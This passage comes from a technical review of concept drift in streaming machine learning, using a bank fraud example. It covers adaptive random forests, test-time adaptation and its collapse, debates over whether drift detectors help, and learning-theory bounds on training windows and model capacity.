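The forest therefore keeps trees that still predict well and replaces the others, usually with trees already partly trained on the new concept. The detectors matter more than the background trees. Removing both the detectors and weighted voting sharply reduced accuracy on drifting streams, but starting each replacement tree from scratch made little difference.

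All this takes memory and time. *Resource-aware Elastic Swap Random Forest for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that the reference version uses 100 trees by default. In the worst case it also keeps 100 background trees, and every example has to pass through all of them.

The forest became the standard comparison for streaming tables partly because it performs well on many kinds of stream with little tuning. Decision trees also suit tables because they can mix numbers with categories and need no rescaling. Researchers could also run the forest easily, since MOA, a popular open-source package for data streams, includes it. *OpenWoud* (2026), which describes a hardware accelerator for the forest, still calls it state of the art. That is doubtful when past data can be stored, since retrained XGBoost beat the forest on the bank transfers and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) found simple retrained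 forests competitive with learners that detect drift.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. The simplest version recomputes the batch-normalization statistics from each new batch and leaves the weights unchanged. Tent, a widely used method, also uses gradient descent to update the scale and shift parameters applied after each normalization. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, these are about 53,000 of the 25.6 million parameters.

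Because it has no labels, Tent minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is high when the network is unsure and zero when it gives one class all the probability. Minimising it makes the network more confident in the class it already prefers, which helps if that class is usually right. But a network that confidently assigns every image to the same class also has zero entropy, so the objective does not rule out this outcome.

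Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur, gradually gave way to another. At medium difficulty, an unadapted ResNet-50 was 17.3% accurate. Refreshing the normalization statistics raised this to 27.9%, but Tent reduced it to 1.4%. Press and colleagues use "collapse" for a fall below the unadapted model's accuracy. ETA, a refinement of Tent that filters out unreliable predictions, scored 1.1%. Using essentially the same loss as ETA but resetting the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps raised accuracy to 38.9%.

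Many later methods use two copies of the network to stabilise the updates. A "student" takes gradient steps towards the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

This is the same update as for the drifting mean, with η = 0.001. The original weights' share in the teacher halves about every 693 steps and is below 0.005% after 10,000 steps. By then the teacher has picked up the student's errors and trains the student on them.

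In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared a teacher whose weights change with one whose weights stay fixed. They ran a sequence of image corruptions once, then 20 times in a row. The unadapted network was 18.0% accurate in both cases.

| Student's training loss | Teacher | One pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the teacher's predictions | Moving average | 27.3% | 7.9% |
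| Match the teacher's predictions | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Match features across altered copies of an image | Moving average | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Match features across altered copies of an image | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% |

The collapse is barely visible after a single pass. Over the 20 passes, refreshing the normalization statistics alone scored 31.4%, so training the student to match a frozen teacher's predictions did not improve the score. Tent scored 11.1%.

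A frozen teacher can do better or worse than an updated one, depending on batch size and stream length. With batches of 64 images, the full version of the CoTTA method scored 52.8% with its usual teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. With batches of 10, the scores were 3.8% and 27.6%. Smaller batches give poorer estimates of the statistics and require more updates for the same number of images. In a 100-pass test of CoTTA, a very slowly changing teacher was ahead of a frozen one after 20 passes but later fell well behind.

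Resets can also be more selective. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, restore the layers nearest the output when predictions concentrate on fewer classes than usual, and restore more layers when the concentration is more extreme. They also pull important weights back towards values from earlier in the stream. On the hardest of Press and colleagues' streams, these changes raised the accuracy of an existing method, ROID, from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets at fixed intervals. On the easiest streams, the gain was only 1.5 points. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of the hard data, which may have favoured their method there.

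These results do not contradict Read, whose gradient steps used true labels. Training a model on its own predictions can reinforce mistakes that true labels could correct.

Like a label-free detector, test-time adaptation is of no use against the gift-card scam.

### Labels, memory and computation

The table compares the methods for a bank that has received 100,000 payments a month for a year. In this example, each retraining run passes over its data ten times, and each use of a payment counts as one gradient computation.

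| Method | Labels needed | Storage besides the current model | Training work in the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on all data | All past labels | 1.2 million payments | 12 million gradient computations |
| Monthly retraining on three months | Latest three months | 300,000 payments | 3 million gradient computations |
| Reset after an alarm | Recent labels, and usually more for the detector | Payments since the change | Depends on the number of alarms |
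| Online gradient steps | Each label as it arrives | None | 100,000 gradient computations |
| Replay of one old payment per new one | Each label as it arrives | A buffer of perhaps 10,000 payments | 200,000 gradient computations |
| Adaptive Random Forest | Each label as it arrives | Up to 100 background trees, plus detectors | 10 to 20 million tree updates |
| Test-time adaptation by gradient steps | None | Often a copy of the original network | 100,000 gradient computations |

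Label delay reduces the memory advantage of online methods. With a delay of one month, even online gradient descent requires about 100,000 stored payments.

Computation is not a serious obstacle for such a small network. A gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight, so 12 million gradients take about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, or about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The bank would wait far longer for the labels.

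## Whether drift detectors improve predictions

A bank can retrain its model whenever a drift detector raises an alarm, or on a schedule without a detector. In February 2026, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argued in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem and that models retrained on simple schedules often predict better than those retrained after alarms. Their argument for schedules is stronger than their argument that detection is ill-posed.

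### The argument about windows

If the concept can change at any time, every example may come from a different distribution. The window of examples that a drift detector observes is then a sample from a mixture of distributions, which may match neither the distribution at the start of the window nor the one at its end.

The next premise is that the measured drift depends on where the detector splits its data. Gower-Winter and colleagues use a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the rise is steady, the two windows look roughly like this:

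| Split | Earlier window | Later window |
|---|---|---|
| After step 10 | mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.04 | mean 5.5, standard deviation 2.78 |
| After step 50 | mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.76 | mean 7.5, standard deviation 1.76 |
| After step 90 | mean 4.5, standard deviation 2.78 | mean 9.5, standard deviation 1.04 |

The means of the two windows differ by 5 wherever the split falls, which is half the true change, and no split gives the right spread for both ends. Almost any detector would still correctly raise an alarm, because the windows differ so much.

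A split can hide other drifts completely. In an earlier example, the mean of the log payment amount rose for ten days and fell back over the next ten. Both halves of that period contain the same mixture of values, so a detector that splits it in the middle misses the change. ADWIN might find it because it tries many splits. False alarms are easier to control than missed drifts, because a well-calibrated test limits false alarms as long as the examples are independent.

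Real streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop*, three detectors each reported between 824 and 989 drifts in one stream of forest data, but nobody knows how many of those drifts were real.

Researchers often judge whether a detector finds real drift by checking whether it improves a model's accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this reasoning the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A detector that finds real drift may raise accuracy, but so may anything else that makes the model retrain more often.

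### Ill-posed or hard to verify

Drift detection is ill-posed if the concept can change in any way. Mathematicians usually call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, several solutions, or one that changes abruptly when the data change slightly. Suppose one stream draws a new mean for every example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then adds independent noise from the same distribution. A second stream never drifts and draws independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The values in both streams have the same distribution, so no test could tell the streams apart.

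Detectors avoid this problem by relying on the assumption that a concept usually lasts for many examples. Under that assumption, the question has a definite answer and a detector's error rates can be estimated. Retraining on a schedule requires much the same assumption, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect recent examples to resemble the next one. The dilemma is therefore no reason to prefer schedules, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that it applies to any choice of training window.

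Verifying drift is a practical problem that experimenters can solve by controlling the drift. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) built the INSECTS streams, in which a classifier identifies flying insects from an optical sensor's readings. Temperature affects how the insects fly, so changing the temperature produces real drift at known times.

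In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) scored ten detectors on 16 INSECTS and synthetic streams. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set number of examples after a drift, and did not penalise repeated alarms for the same drift. ADWIN was among the best at finding drifts but raised more false alarms than Page-Hinkley and DDM. No detector was best on every measure.

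They also found that the ranking of detectors could depend on the model being monitored. On one stream with gradual drift, they compared DDM, ADWIN and a relative of Page-Hinkley using a score that combines delay, missed drifts and false alarms. DDM came first when it monitored naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and last when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. DDM's average interval between false alarms fell from 238,456 examples with naive Bayes to 1,408 with the tree.

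Drift detection therefore seems hard to verify rather than ill-posed. Experimenters can score a detector when they know when the drift occurred, but the score may not hold for another model, and a bank still cannot check most alarms on its own data stream.

### When neighbouring labels agree

Accuracy is an especially poor test of a detector when neighbouring examples tend to have the same label. The best-known case is the Electricity stream, which contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. The stream doesn't mark where drift occurs, so the experiments in *AIBL* (2026), for example, measure only how well each method predicts.

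Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label, which records whether the electricity price rose or fell. The price falls 58% of the time, so if each label were independent of the last, the rule would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It was right 85% of the time, because rises and falls come in long runs. Only two of the eleven stream classifiers in the same test beat it.

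Žliobaitė then showed how this makes a useless detector look good, using a classifier that predicts the most common label since its last reset, with random alarms triggering the resets. The classifier scores 58% if it never resets, because it always predicts "down", and 85% if it resets after every example, because it then repeats the last label. Accuracy rose with the number of alarms, although they had nothing to do with drift.

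This casts doubt on some earlier results. Ross and three coauthors found in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) that detection made classifiers much more accurate on Electricity, but they acknowledged that their model ignored possible dependence between examples. Read's comparison in the previous section is also less informative than it looks. Its best score on Electricity was 86.2%, about one point above the last-label rule, and its nearest-neighbour method did worse than the rule.

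The problem also occurs in streams without long runs of labels. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) generated 500 synthetic streams with known drift times and rebuilt a classifier whenever a simulated detector raised a random alarm. Accuracy was higher when the detector missed fewer drifts, but it also tended to be higher when the detector raised more false alarms. The pattern was the same for all five types of classifier, including a small neural network.

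### The experiment on eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared detectors with simpler strategies on 11 streams from the collection that Souza and colleagues assembled. The table shows prequential accuracy on five of those streams. The task in Forest Covertype is to predict the type of forest at a location, and the task in Rialto is to identify which of ten buildings beside Venice's Rialto bridge appears in a webcam image as the light and weather change.

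| Method | Electricity | Forest Covertype | INSECTS-Abrupt | INSECTS-Incremental | Rialto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Random forest trained once on 100 examples | 62.6% | 67.3% | 55.8% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Random forest retrained on recent examples | 81.9% | 78.1% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 80.3% |
| Random forest retrained on all past examples | 78.2% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 55.0% | 81.3% |
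| Adaptive Random Forest, updated after every example | 88.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 58.7% | 72.8% |
| Adaptive Random Forest, updated on the same schedule as the retrained forests | 81.1% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 56.8% | 63.3% |

The forest trained once did very badly on INSECTS-Incremental and Rialto. It had only 100 training examples, so some of its errors may have nothing to do with drift. On INSECTS-Incremental, the forest retrained on recent data also had the advantage of more examples, 500 at a time. But on Rialto the retrained forest had only 50 at a time and still scored 66 points more, so the age of the data must explain most of that gap. Retraining did not help on a weather stream outside the table, where the forest trained once scored 72.8% and the retrained one scored 72.1%.

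The retrained forests had no drift detector, yet they came close to the Adaptive Random Forest or beat it on several streams. They were also at a disadvantage because they updated only every 50 examples, or every 500 on INSECTS and 5,000 on Forest Covertype. When the Adaptive Random Forest updated after every example, it beat the forest retrained on recent data on 10 of the 11 streams and the forest retrained on all past data on 6. When it updated on the same schedule as the retrained forests, those numbers fell to 4 and 3.

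Its largest loss, almost 20 points, was on Forest Covertype, where no method in the experiment beat repeating the last label. Much of its lead there probably came from access to the previous few labels. A bank that waits weeks for labels could not use runs of identical labels in this way.

Detectors can still improve predictions, and resetting a model on a fixed schedule can do serious damage if the interval is wrong. A Hoeffding tree on its own scored 27.3% on Rialto. Resetting it after ADWIN alarms raised this to 44.5%, while resetting it every 60 examples raised it to 53.9%. On INSECTS-Incremental, ADWIN raised the tree's score from 48.1% to 52.8%, but the fixed resets cut it to 33.3%, presumably because 60 examples are too few to learn to separate six classes.

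The experiment also changes more than one thing at a time, because the retrained forests grow ordinary decision trees, which can use stored examples more efficiently than Hoeffding trees. The earlier test of the Adaptive Random Forest without detectors suggests that they can still matter a great deal to a learner with no other way to forget.

Gower-Winter and colleagues did not test a neural network, but other work suggests that networks can do well with scheduled retraining. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), a periodically retrained network had the best average accuracy, 96.7%, while the best model without retraining scored 84.2%. This comparison shows the value of retraining, but not whether retraining on a schedule works better than retraining when a detector signals drift.

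### Alarms and schedules with a limited budget

In a follow-up experiment, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, ranked 15 learners and two simple baselines on a larger set of 24 streams. A Hoeffding tree had an average rank of 11.6, and resetting it after alarms improved this to between 7.9 and 8.7, depending on the detector. An ordinary decision tree, retrained every 50 examples on the latest 500, averaged 5.2. Detection therefore helped, but less than replacing the learner and storing a few hundred examples.

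The most direct comparison of retraining after alarms and retraining on a schedule uses the same model for both. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) trained a linear classifier by gradient descent and allowed 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings per stream. Each new model took some time to train and deploy. The table shows the average accuracy of a model frozen between retrainings, measured after the drift began in synthetic streams of 10,000 examples.

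| When the model retrains | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly outperformed the alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. Its small disadvantage under recurring drift could be due to chance. The alarms did worse mostly because they used their retraining budget badly. When new models took effect quickly, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget.

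When the classifier also took a gradient step on every example, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. On the synthetic streams, its accuracy was 77.4% without any full retraining and 77.2% when ADWIN alarms triggered it. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. This agrees with Read's case for continuous adaptation, but Dasari used a linear model with immediate labels, and a deep network might respond differently.

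### The blind spot

A model that adapts continuously may recover from drift so quickly that its errors disappear before a detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Minato, Popineau and colleagues studied this effect in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (October 2026), using an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees and a separate detector that monitored the forest's errors.

They used the moving boundary from an earlier section, which shifts from x₀ + x₁ = 0 to x₀ + x₁ = b and causes an initial jump in error of Δe. The external detector was a close relative of Page-Hinkley that accumulates evidence S:

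$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-\delta\big).$$

Here p₀ is the error rate before the drift. The error e, the tolerance δ = 0.01 and the alarm threshold λ work as in the Page-Hinkley test, so S grows by about Δe − δ per example while the error stays high. With λ = 25, an alarm would come about 78 examples after the error rate jumps by 0.33, or about 51 after it jumps by 0.50. Once the forest recovers, S falls back towards zero.

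Larger jumps add evidence faster, but they also make the forest adapt faster. The highest value of S averaged about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but only 19 for a jump of 0.50. At λ = 25, the rate of missed drifts therefore followed a U-shaped curve. The detector missed every drift with a jump below 0.11, only 8% of those near 0.33, and 96% of those at 0.50. At λ = 50, it missed more than 99% of drifts, whatever their size. At λ = 8, it reliably detected jumps above 0.15, but a threshold this low causes many false alarms once the model makes some ordinary errors.

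To find out how the forest recovers, Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of drift with some of the forest's mechanisms switched off. Incremental learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, while the first tree replacement removed 0.71%. These shares depend on the order in which the mechanisms were tested, because incremental learning came first and replacement was measured only on the error that remained.

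Replacement still had a large effect on detection. With λ = 50 and a jump of 0.33, the detector found none of 100 drifts in the normal forest, 18 when the forest could replace only one tree, and 49 when it could replace no trees. The last few errors can determine whether S reaches the threshold.

The blind spot affects detectors that accumulate errors. ADWIN compares windows instead. When it ran its test as often as the detectors inside the forest, it missed fewer than 5% of drifts with jumps above 0.30. In the River software library, an external ADWIN tests only every 32 examples by default, and with that setting it missed more than half of the drifts with jumps above 0.35.

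On noisy real data, the main problem was false alarms. One INSECTS stream contains a single gradual drift, but Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms when monitoring a Hoeffding tree and 86 when monitoring the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to unnecessary tree replacements, which bring in poorly trained trees and cause short bursts of errors.

A missed alarm does little harm to predictions if the forest has already recovered. Removing the forest's internal detectors makes drift easier to detect but can reduce accuracy far more. Without them, the monitor never missed a large jump, but after a jump of 0.50 the forest's accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues leave open whether gradient updates in a neural network make drift hard to detect in the same way. This cannot happen with a frozen network, because its errors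 persist until the data change again or someone updates it.

### Other reasons to use a detector

People may need to know about drift even when a model can adapt without them. If an alarm leads the bank's investigators to the gift-card scam, they can warn customers and limit suspicious purchases. A model that retrains every night without alerting anyone would not prompt them to do this. For this purpose, what matters is how quickly a detector responds to drift and how often it raises false alarms, and the accuracy comparisons above are largely irrelevant.

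Detectors can also save computation, but how much depends on the retraining method they replace. On the Electricity stream, retraining on all past examples after every 50 new ones would process about 20.5 million examples in total. Retraining on only the latest 50 would process about 45,000, roughly one pass over the data, so a detector could save little.

False alarms can also use up the savings. Dasari tried to include a dataset of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, ADWIN used its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the drift. Retraining on a schedule and again after alarms might combine the strengths of both methods, but Dasari did not test this.

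A more ambitious use of drift detectors is to find which examples have become misleading. Most detectors identify when drift occurred but not which inputs it affected. After the gift-card scam, only the old gift-card payments are out of date, but a full reset also discards the other 90% of payments.

Gower-Winter and Krempl address this with a decision tree that treats an example's arrival time as an extra input during training. If splitting a group of examples by time separates the labels much better than splitting by any ordinary input, the tree drops the older examples in that group whose labels no longer match recent ones. It keeps old examples in other groups, and can restore the dropped ones if their concept returns. It compares only the proportions of labels, so it can miss a change in which two classes swap places but remain equally common.

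With the latest 500 examples, this tree had an average rank of 4.8 on the 24 streams, slightly better than the ordinary tree's 5.2. Gower-Winter and Krempl also used the tree to choose training examples for neural networks on a synthetic stream with a moving boundary. This raised a deep network's Cohen's kappa from 0.39 to 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect prediction. They did not try a network trained only on recent examples, which might have improved just as much.

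## How the rate of drift limits a model's data and capacity

A bank that retrains on recent payments must decide how many to use. A short window of payments gives the model few examples, while a long one includes some from outdated concepts. Learning theory relates the best window length to the model's capacity and the rate of drift, and the same calculation gives a limit on how large a model the bank can usefully train.

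### Measuring capacity and drift

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced VC dimension in 1971. A class of classifiers shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, written ν, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

A rule that calls a payment fraudulent if its amount exceeds some cutoff can give a single payment either label, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff makes the smaller of two payments fraudulent and the larger one genuine, so this class of rules has ν = 1. The class of flat boundaries on d inputs has ν = d + 1, which is 19 for the bank's 18 inputs. If ν is high, the class can fit many examples whatever their labels are, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model will predict the next example correctly.

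Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_z\big|P(z)-Q(z)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Like the Hellinger distance, it ranges from 0 to 1. A classifier making a mistake is one such event, so its error rates under P and Q differ by at most this distance.

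The difference can be much smaller. In the earlier gift-card examples, the scam moves the joint distribution by 0.002 and new customers move it by 0.2. The error of the rule that labels every payment genuine rises by 0.2 percentage points in both cases.

### The best window

Suppose successive distributions differ by at most Δ, and a learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the latest r examples. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the resulting error into two parts. The statistical error arises because r examples give only a rough estimate of each classifier's error rate, and it is of order √(ν/r) for all classifiers in the class at once. The drift error arises because the examples come from earlier distributions. The distribution j steps ago is at most jΔ away from the current one, so the drift error is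 at most about rΔ.

With all constants set to one, the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most

$$B(r)=\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}}+r\Delta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the smallest bound:

$$r^*=\left(\frac{\nu}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad B(r^*)\approx1.89\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

If Δ = 0.00001 and the drift always went in the same direction, the distribution could change completely over 100,000 payments, which is one month for this bank.

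| Window r | Bound for ν = 100 | Bound for ν = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 3.17 |
| 6,300 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| 29,000 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 1.03 | 1.32 |

The best windows are about 6,300 and 29,000 examples long. Multiplying the capacity by 100 makes both the best window and the smallest bound 4.6 times as large. The bound of 0.88 is useless, because random guessing between two classes has an error rate of 0.5.

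With drift, examples beyond r* do more harm than good, whereas without it the learner's error could be made arbitrarily small by collecting more examples. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the bound doubles. The best learning rate in Cutler and colleagues' formula follows the same pattern.

If labels arrive D examples late, every example in the window is D steps older, which adds DΔ to the bound regardless of the window's size. For this bank, a week's delay is about 23,000 payments and adds 0.23, more than the whole bound for ν = 100 without delay.

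Neural networks show a similar trade-off in practice. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a network that detects anomalies. After a drift, the network with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but eventually performed better.

### Where the cube root comes from

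Helmbold and Long began this line of work with *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991). In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994), they introduced the problem through Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke to an unfamiliar world. They asked how long someone can sleep between looks at the world before losing touch with it. Their learner uses only the most recent examples and chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them.

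Helmbold and Long assumed that the inputs keep the same distribution and that some classifier in the class always gives the correct labels. The statistical error is then only about ν/r, ignoring logarithmic factors. Minimising ν/r + rΔ gives a window of √(ν/Δ) and a bound of 2√(νΔ). For ν = 100 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is about 3,200 examples and the bound is about 0.06, a third of the earlier figure.

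In 1992, Peter Bartlett proposed a model in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes by at most Δ at each step. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, studied this model without assuming that any classifier in the class is perfect. They showed that a learner can get within ε of the best classifier if Δ is at most of order ε³/ν, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no learner can guarantee this under faster drift. The smallest ε a learner can guarantee therefore grows as the cube root of νΔ, again up to a logarithmic factor. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithmic factor.

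Noisy labels alone do not force the slower cube-root rate. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study labels that flip at random, each with a probability below one half by at least a fixed amount. If the class contains the true rule, the best achievable excess error is still of order √(νΔ), up to logarithms. But the error of their reasonably fast algorithm for flat boundaries scales with Δ^(1/3), and they give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better.

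### Choosing capacity before the drift rate is known

The bounds so far compare a learner with the best classifier in its own class. A small model also has an approximation error, because even its best classifier may be poor. Adding this error gives

$$\text{total error}\lesssim a(\nu)+1.89\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3},$$

where a(ν) is the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves. Suppose a is 0.20 for a small model with ν = 100 and 0.05 for a large one with ν = 10,000.

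| Drift per example Δ | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The better choice depends on the drift rate, which the bank does not know when it designs the network. If it picks the large model and drift is fast, no window holds enough recent data to train it. If it picks the small model and drift is slow, most of the error comes from the architecture, and more data cannot remove it. The small model may also fail to achieve the faster √(νΔ) rate, which requires the model class to contain the true rule.

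These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual crossing point may differ from one part in ten million. An engineer can also limit the capacity that a network with a fixed architecture uses by restricting the weights or stopping training early. Hedge backpropagation, the subject of the next section, weights classifiers at several depths while the stream runs.

### Abrupt changes in the inputs

A bound that assumes small steps is of little use when a bank takes over a competitor and its mix of payments changes overnight. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, analyse a stream where one rule labels every example but the input distribution jumps at unannounced times. The jumps divide the stream into at most n periods, called epochs.

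They define an "epoch dimension", the largest number of labels an adversary can request over n epochs if it chooses each epoch's points after seeing all earlier labels, and every combination of labels must fit some rule in the class that stays fixed across epochs. It equals the VC dimension when n = 1. For a flat boundary on d inputs, it is dn + 1, so the bank's 18 inputs give 19 for one epoch and 217 for twelve. If the rule could also change between epochs, the count would be 12 × 19 = 228. In the worst case, then, virtual drift raises the count for this class almost as much as real drift does.

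This effect depends on more than VC dimension. The class of fraud rules with separate cutoffs for online and in-shop payments has ν = 2, and so does the class with one online cutoff and a yes-or-no verdict on a single merchant. Over twelve epochs, however, the first has an epoch dimension of 24 and the second only 13. A jump can reveal that the learner's estimate of a cutoff is still imprecise, whereas one example permanently determines the verdict on a merchant.

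Aberlé and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any learner to make, on average, at least about 0.32 mistakes per unit of epoch dimension, which comes to 69 mistakes for the bank's flat boundary over twelve epochs. Their algorithm doesn't need n as an input, but its guarantee is much looser, allowing up to about 39,000 mistakes over a million payments.

### Finding the window from the data

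The formula for r* requires Δ, which nobody can measure directly when each distribution produces only one example. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, found a way round this for streams with noise-free labels. Roughly, their learner uses the longest recent window on which some classifier in the class makes very few mistakes. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm also works with noisy labels:

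1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. For every classifier in the class, compare its error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r, and find the largest difference.
3. If that difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a statistical margin of order √(ν/r), double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest r examples.

Doubling the window reduces the statistical error by a known factor. If no classifier's error rate changes much between the two windows, the extra drift error is small enough to justify the larger window. A large change for any classifier means that at least one distribution in the larger window must be far from the current one. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term. They also show that no algorithm can do substantially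 better in the worst case.

One round of training can be enough for Step 2, without checking each of infinitely many classifiers. The learner flips the labels of the newer half of the examples and trains a classifier on both halves. If the training error is low, the classifier mostly matches the original labels in the older half but not in the newer half, so the two halves differ.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm improves most on a preset window when drift is slower than expected or keeps reversing. In one of their examples, the distribution moves by a small Δ at every step but never gets further than Δ from where it is now, so its path length grows without limit. A learner whose window was set from Δ alone would discard old examples unnecessarily, but their algorithm can use all of them.

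The algorithm is also very slow to discard old data. In the earlier example, the boundary moved to b = 1 and raised a frozen network's error by 26 points. For a flat boundary on two inputs, ν = 3. With S(r) = √(ν/r) and no chance variation, the algorithm would keep using the full history until about 3,400 examples after the move. ADWIN, which monitors the errors of a single model, needed about 122 in the earlier calculation. With ν = 100, the algorithm's delay would be about 111,000 examples, or more than a month of payments. The delays are this long because the guarantee covers every classifier in the class. The constants are rough, but the delay for a deep network would clearly be far longer.

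Step 2 is also hard to carry out for a network, because nobody can be sure of finding the weights with the lowest training error. Mazzetto and Upfal can replace the exact answer with an approximation of known quality, but ordinary gradient descent does not guarantee the quality of its answer.

### Running several copies of a network

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents AWE, a method that treats the network and its training procedure as a black box and runs several copies started at different times, instead of searching over all possible weights. Examples arrive in batches, and each batch's labels arrive after the copies have made their predictions.

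The starting times follow a fixed pattern of long and short overlapping intervals. Each copy trains only on data from its own interval and stops running when the interval ends. Over T batches, the number of copies running at once is of order log T, so doubling the length of the stream adds only a few. Baby and colleagues prove that if the distribution changes and then stays constant, some running copy has trained only on data from the new distribution, and on at least a quarter of the training data since the change.

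An older method called SAOL also runs copies over different intervals, but it lacks this guarantee. In one example, the distribution changes after the first batch, and by the ninth batch there are seven batches of new data. Each of SAOL's active copies has trained on at most one of those seven batches because it started too recently.

AWE then estimates each copy's current accuracy by applying Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling test to a held-out part of each labelled batch. If a copy is about as accurate on the latest r batches as on the latest 2r, AWE doubles r, which makes the estimate more precise. It weights the copies by estimated accuracy to form an ensemble, then predicts with the ensemble or the best single copy, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy.

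Baby and colleagues tested AWE on three datasets from the Wild-Time benchmark, using five methods to train the underlying network. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same method without AWE.

| Task | AWE, average of five | AWE, smallest to largest | SAOL, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite image | +1.9 | +0.6 to +3.2 | −4.1 |
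| News topic from headline | +0.8 | +0.7 to +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Field of research from paper title | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.7 | −3.1 |

AWE improved accuracy in all 15 combinations, while SAOL reduced it in 12. AWE's gains are modest for a method that trains several networks instead of one, and some may come from ensembling, which often improves accuracy even without drift. AWE usually did better than versions restricted to intervals of a single length, but those versions also had fewer copies to combine. Its accuracy sometimes dropped at abrupt changes because its estimates came from earlier batches.

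AWE needs little held-out data to choose among a few trained copies of a network, however many weights each copy has. But the best copy's error on the new concept still depends on the network and how it was trained, and Baby and colleagues give no general bound on that error. Their theory therefore does not remove the need for more data to train a larger network.

### How far the theory applies to deep networks

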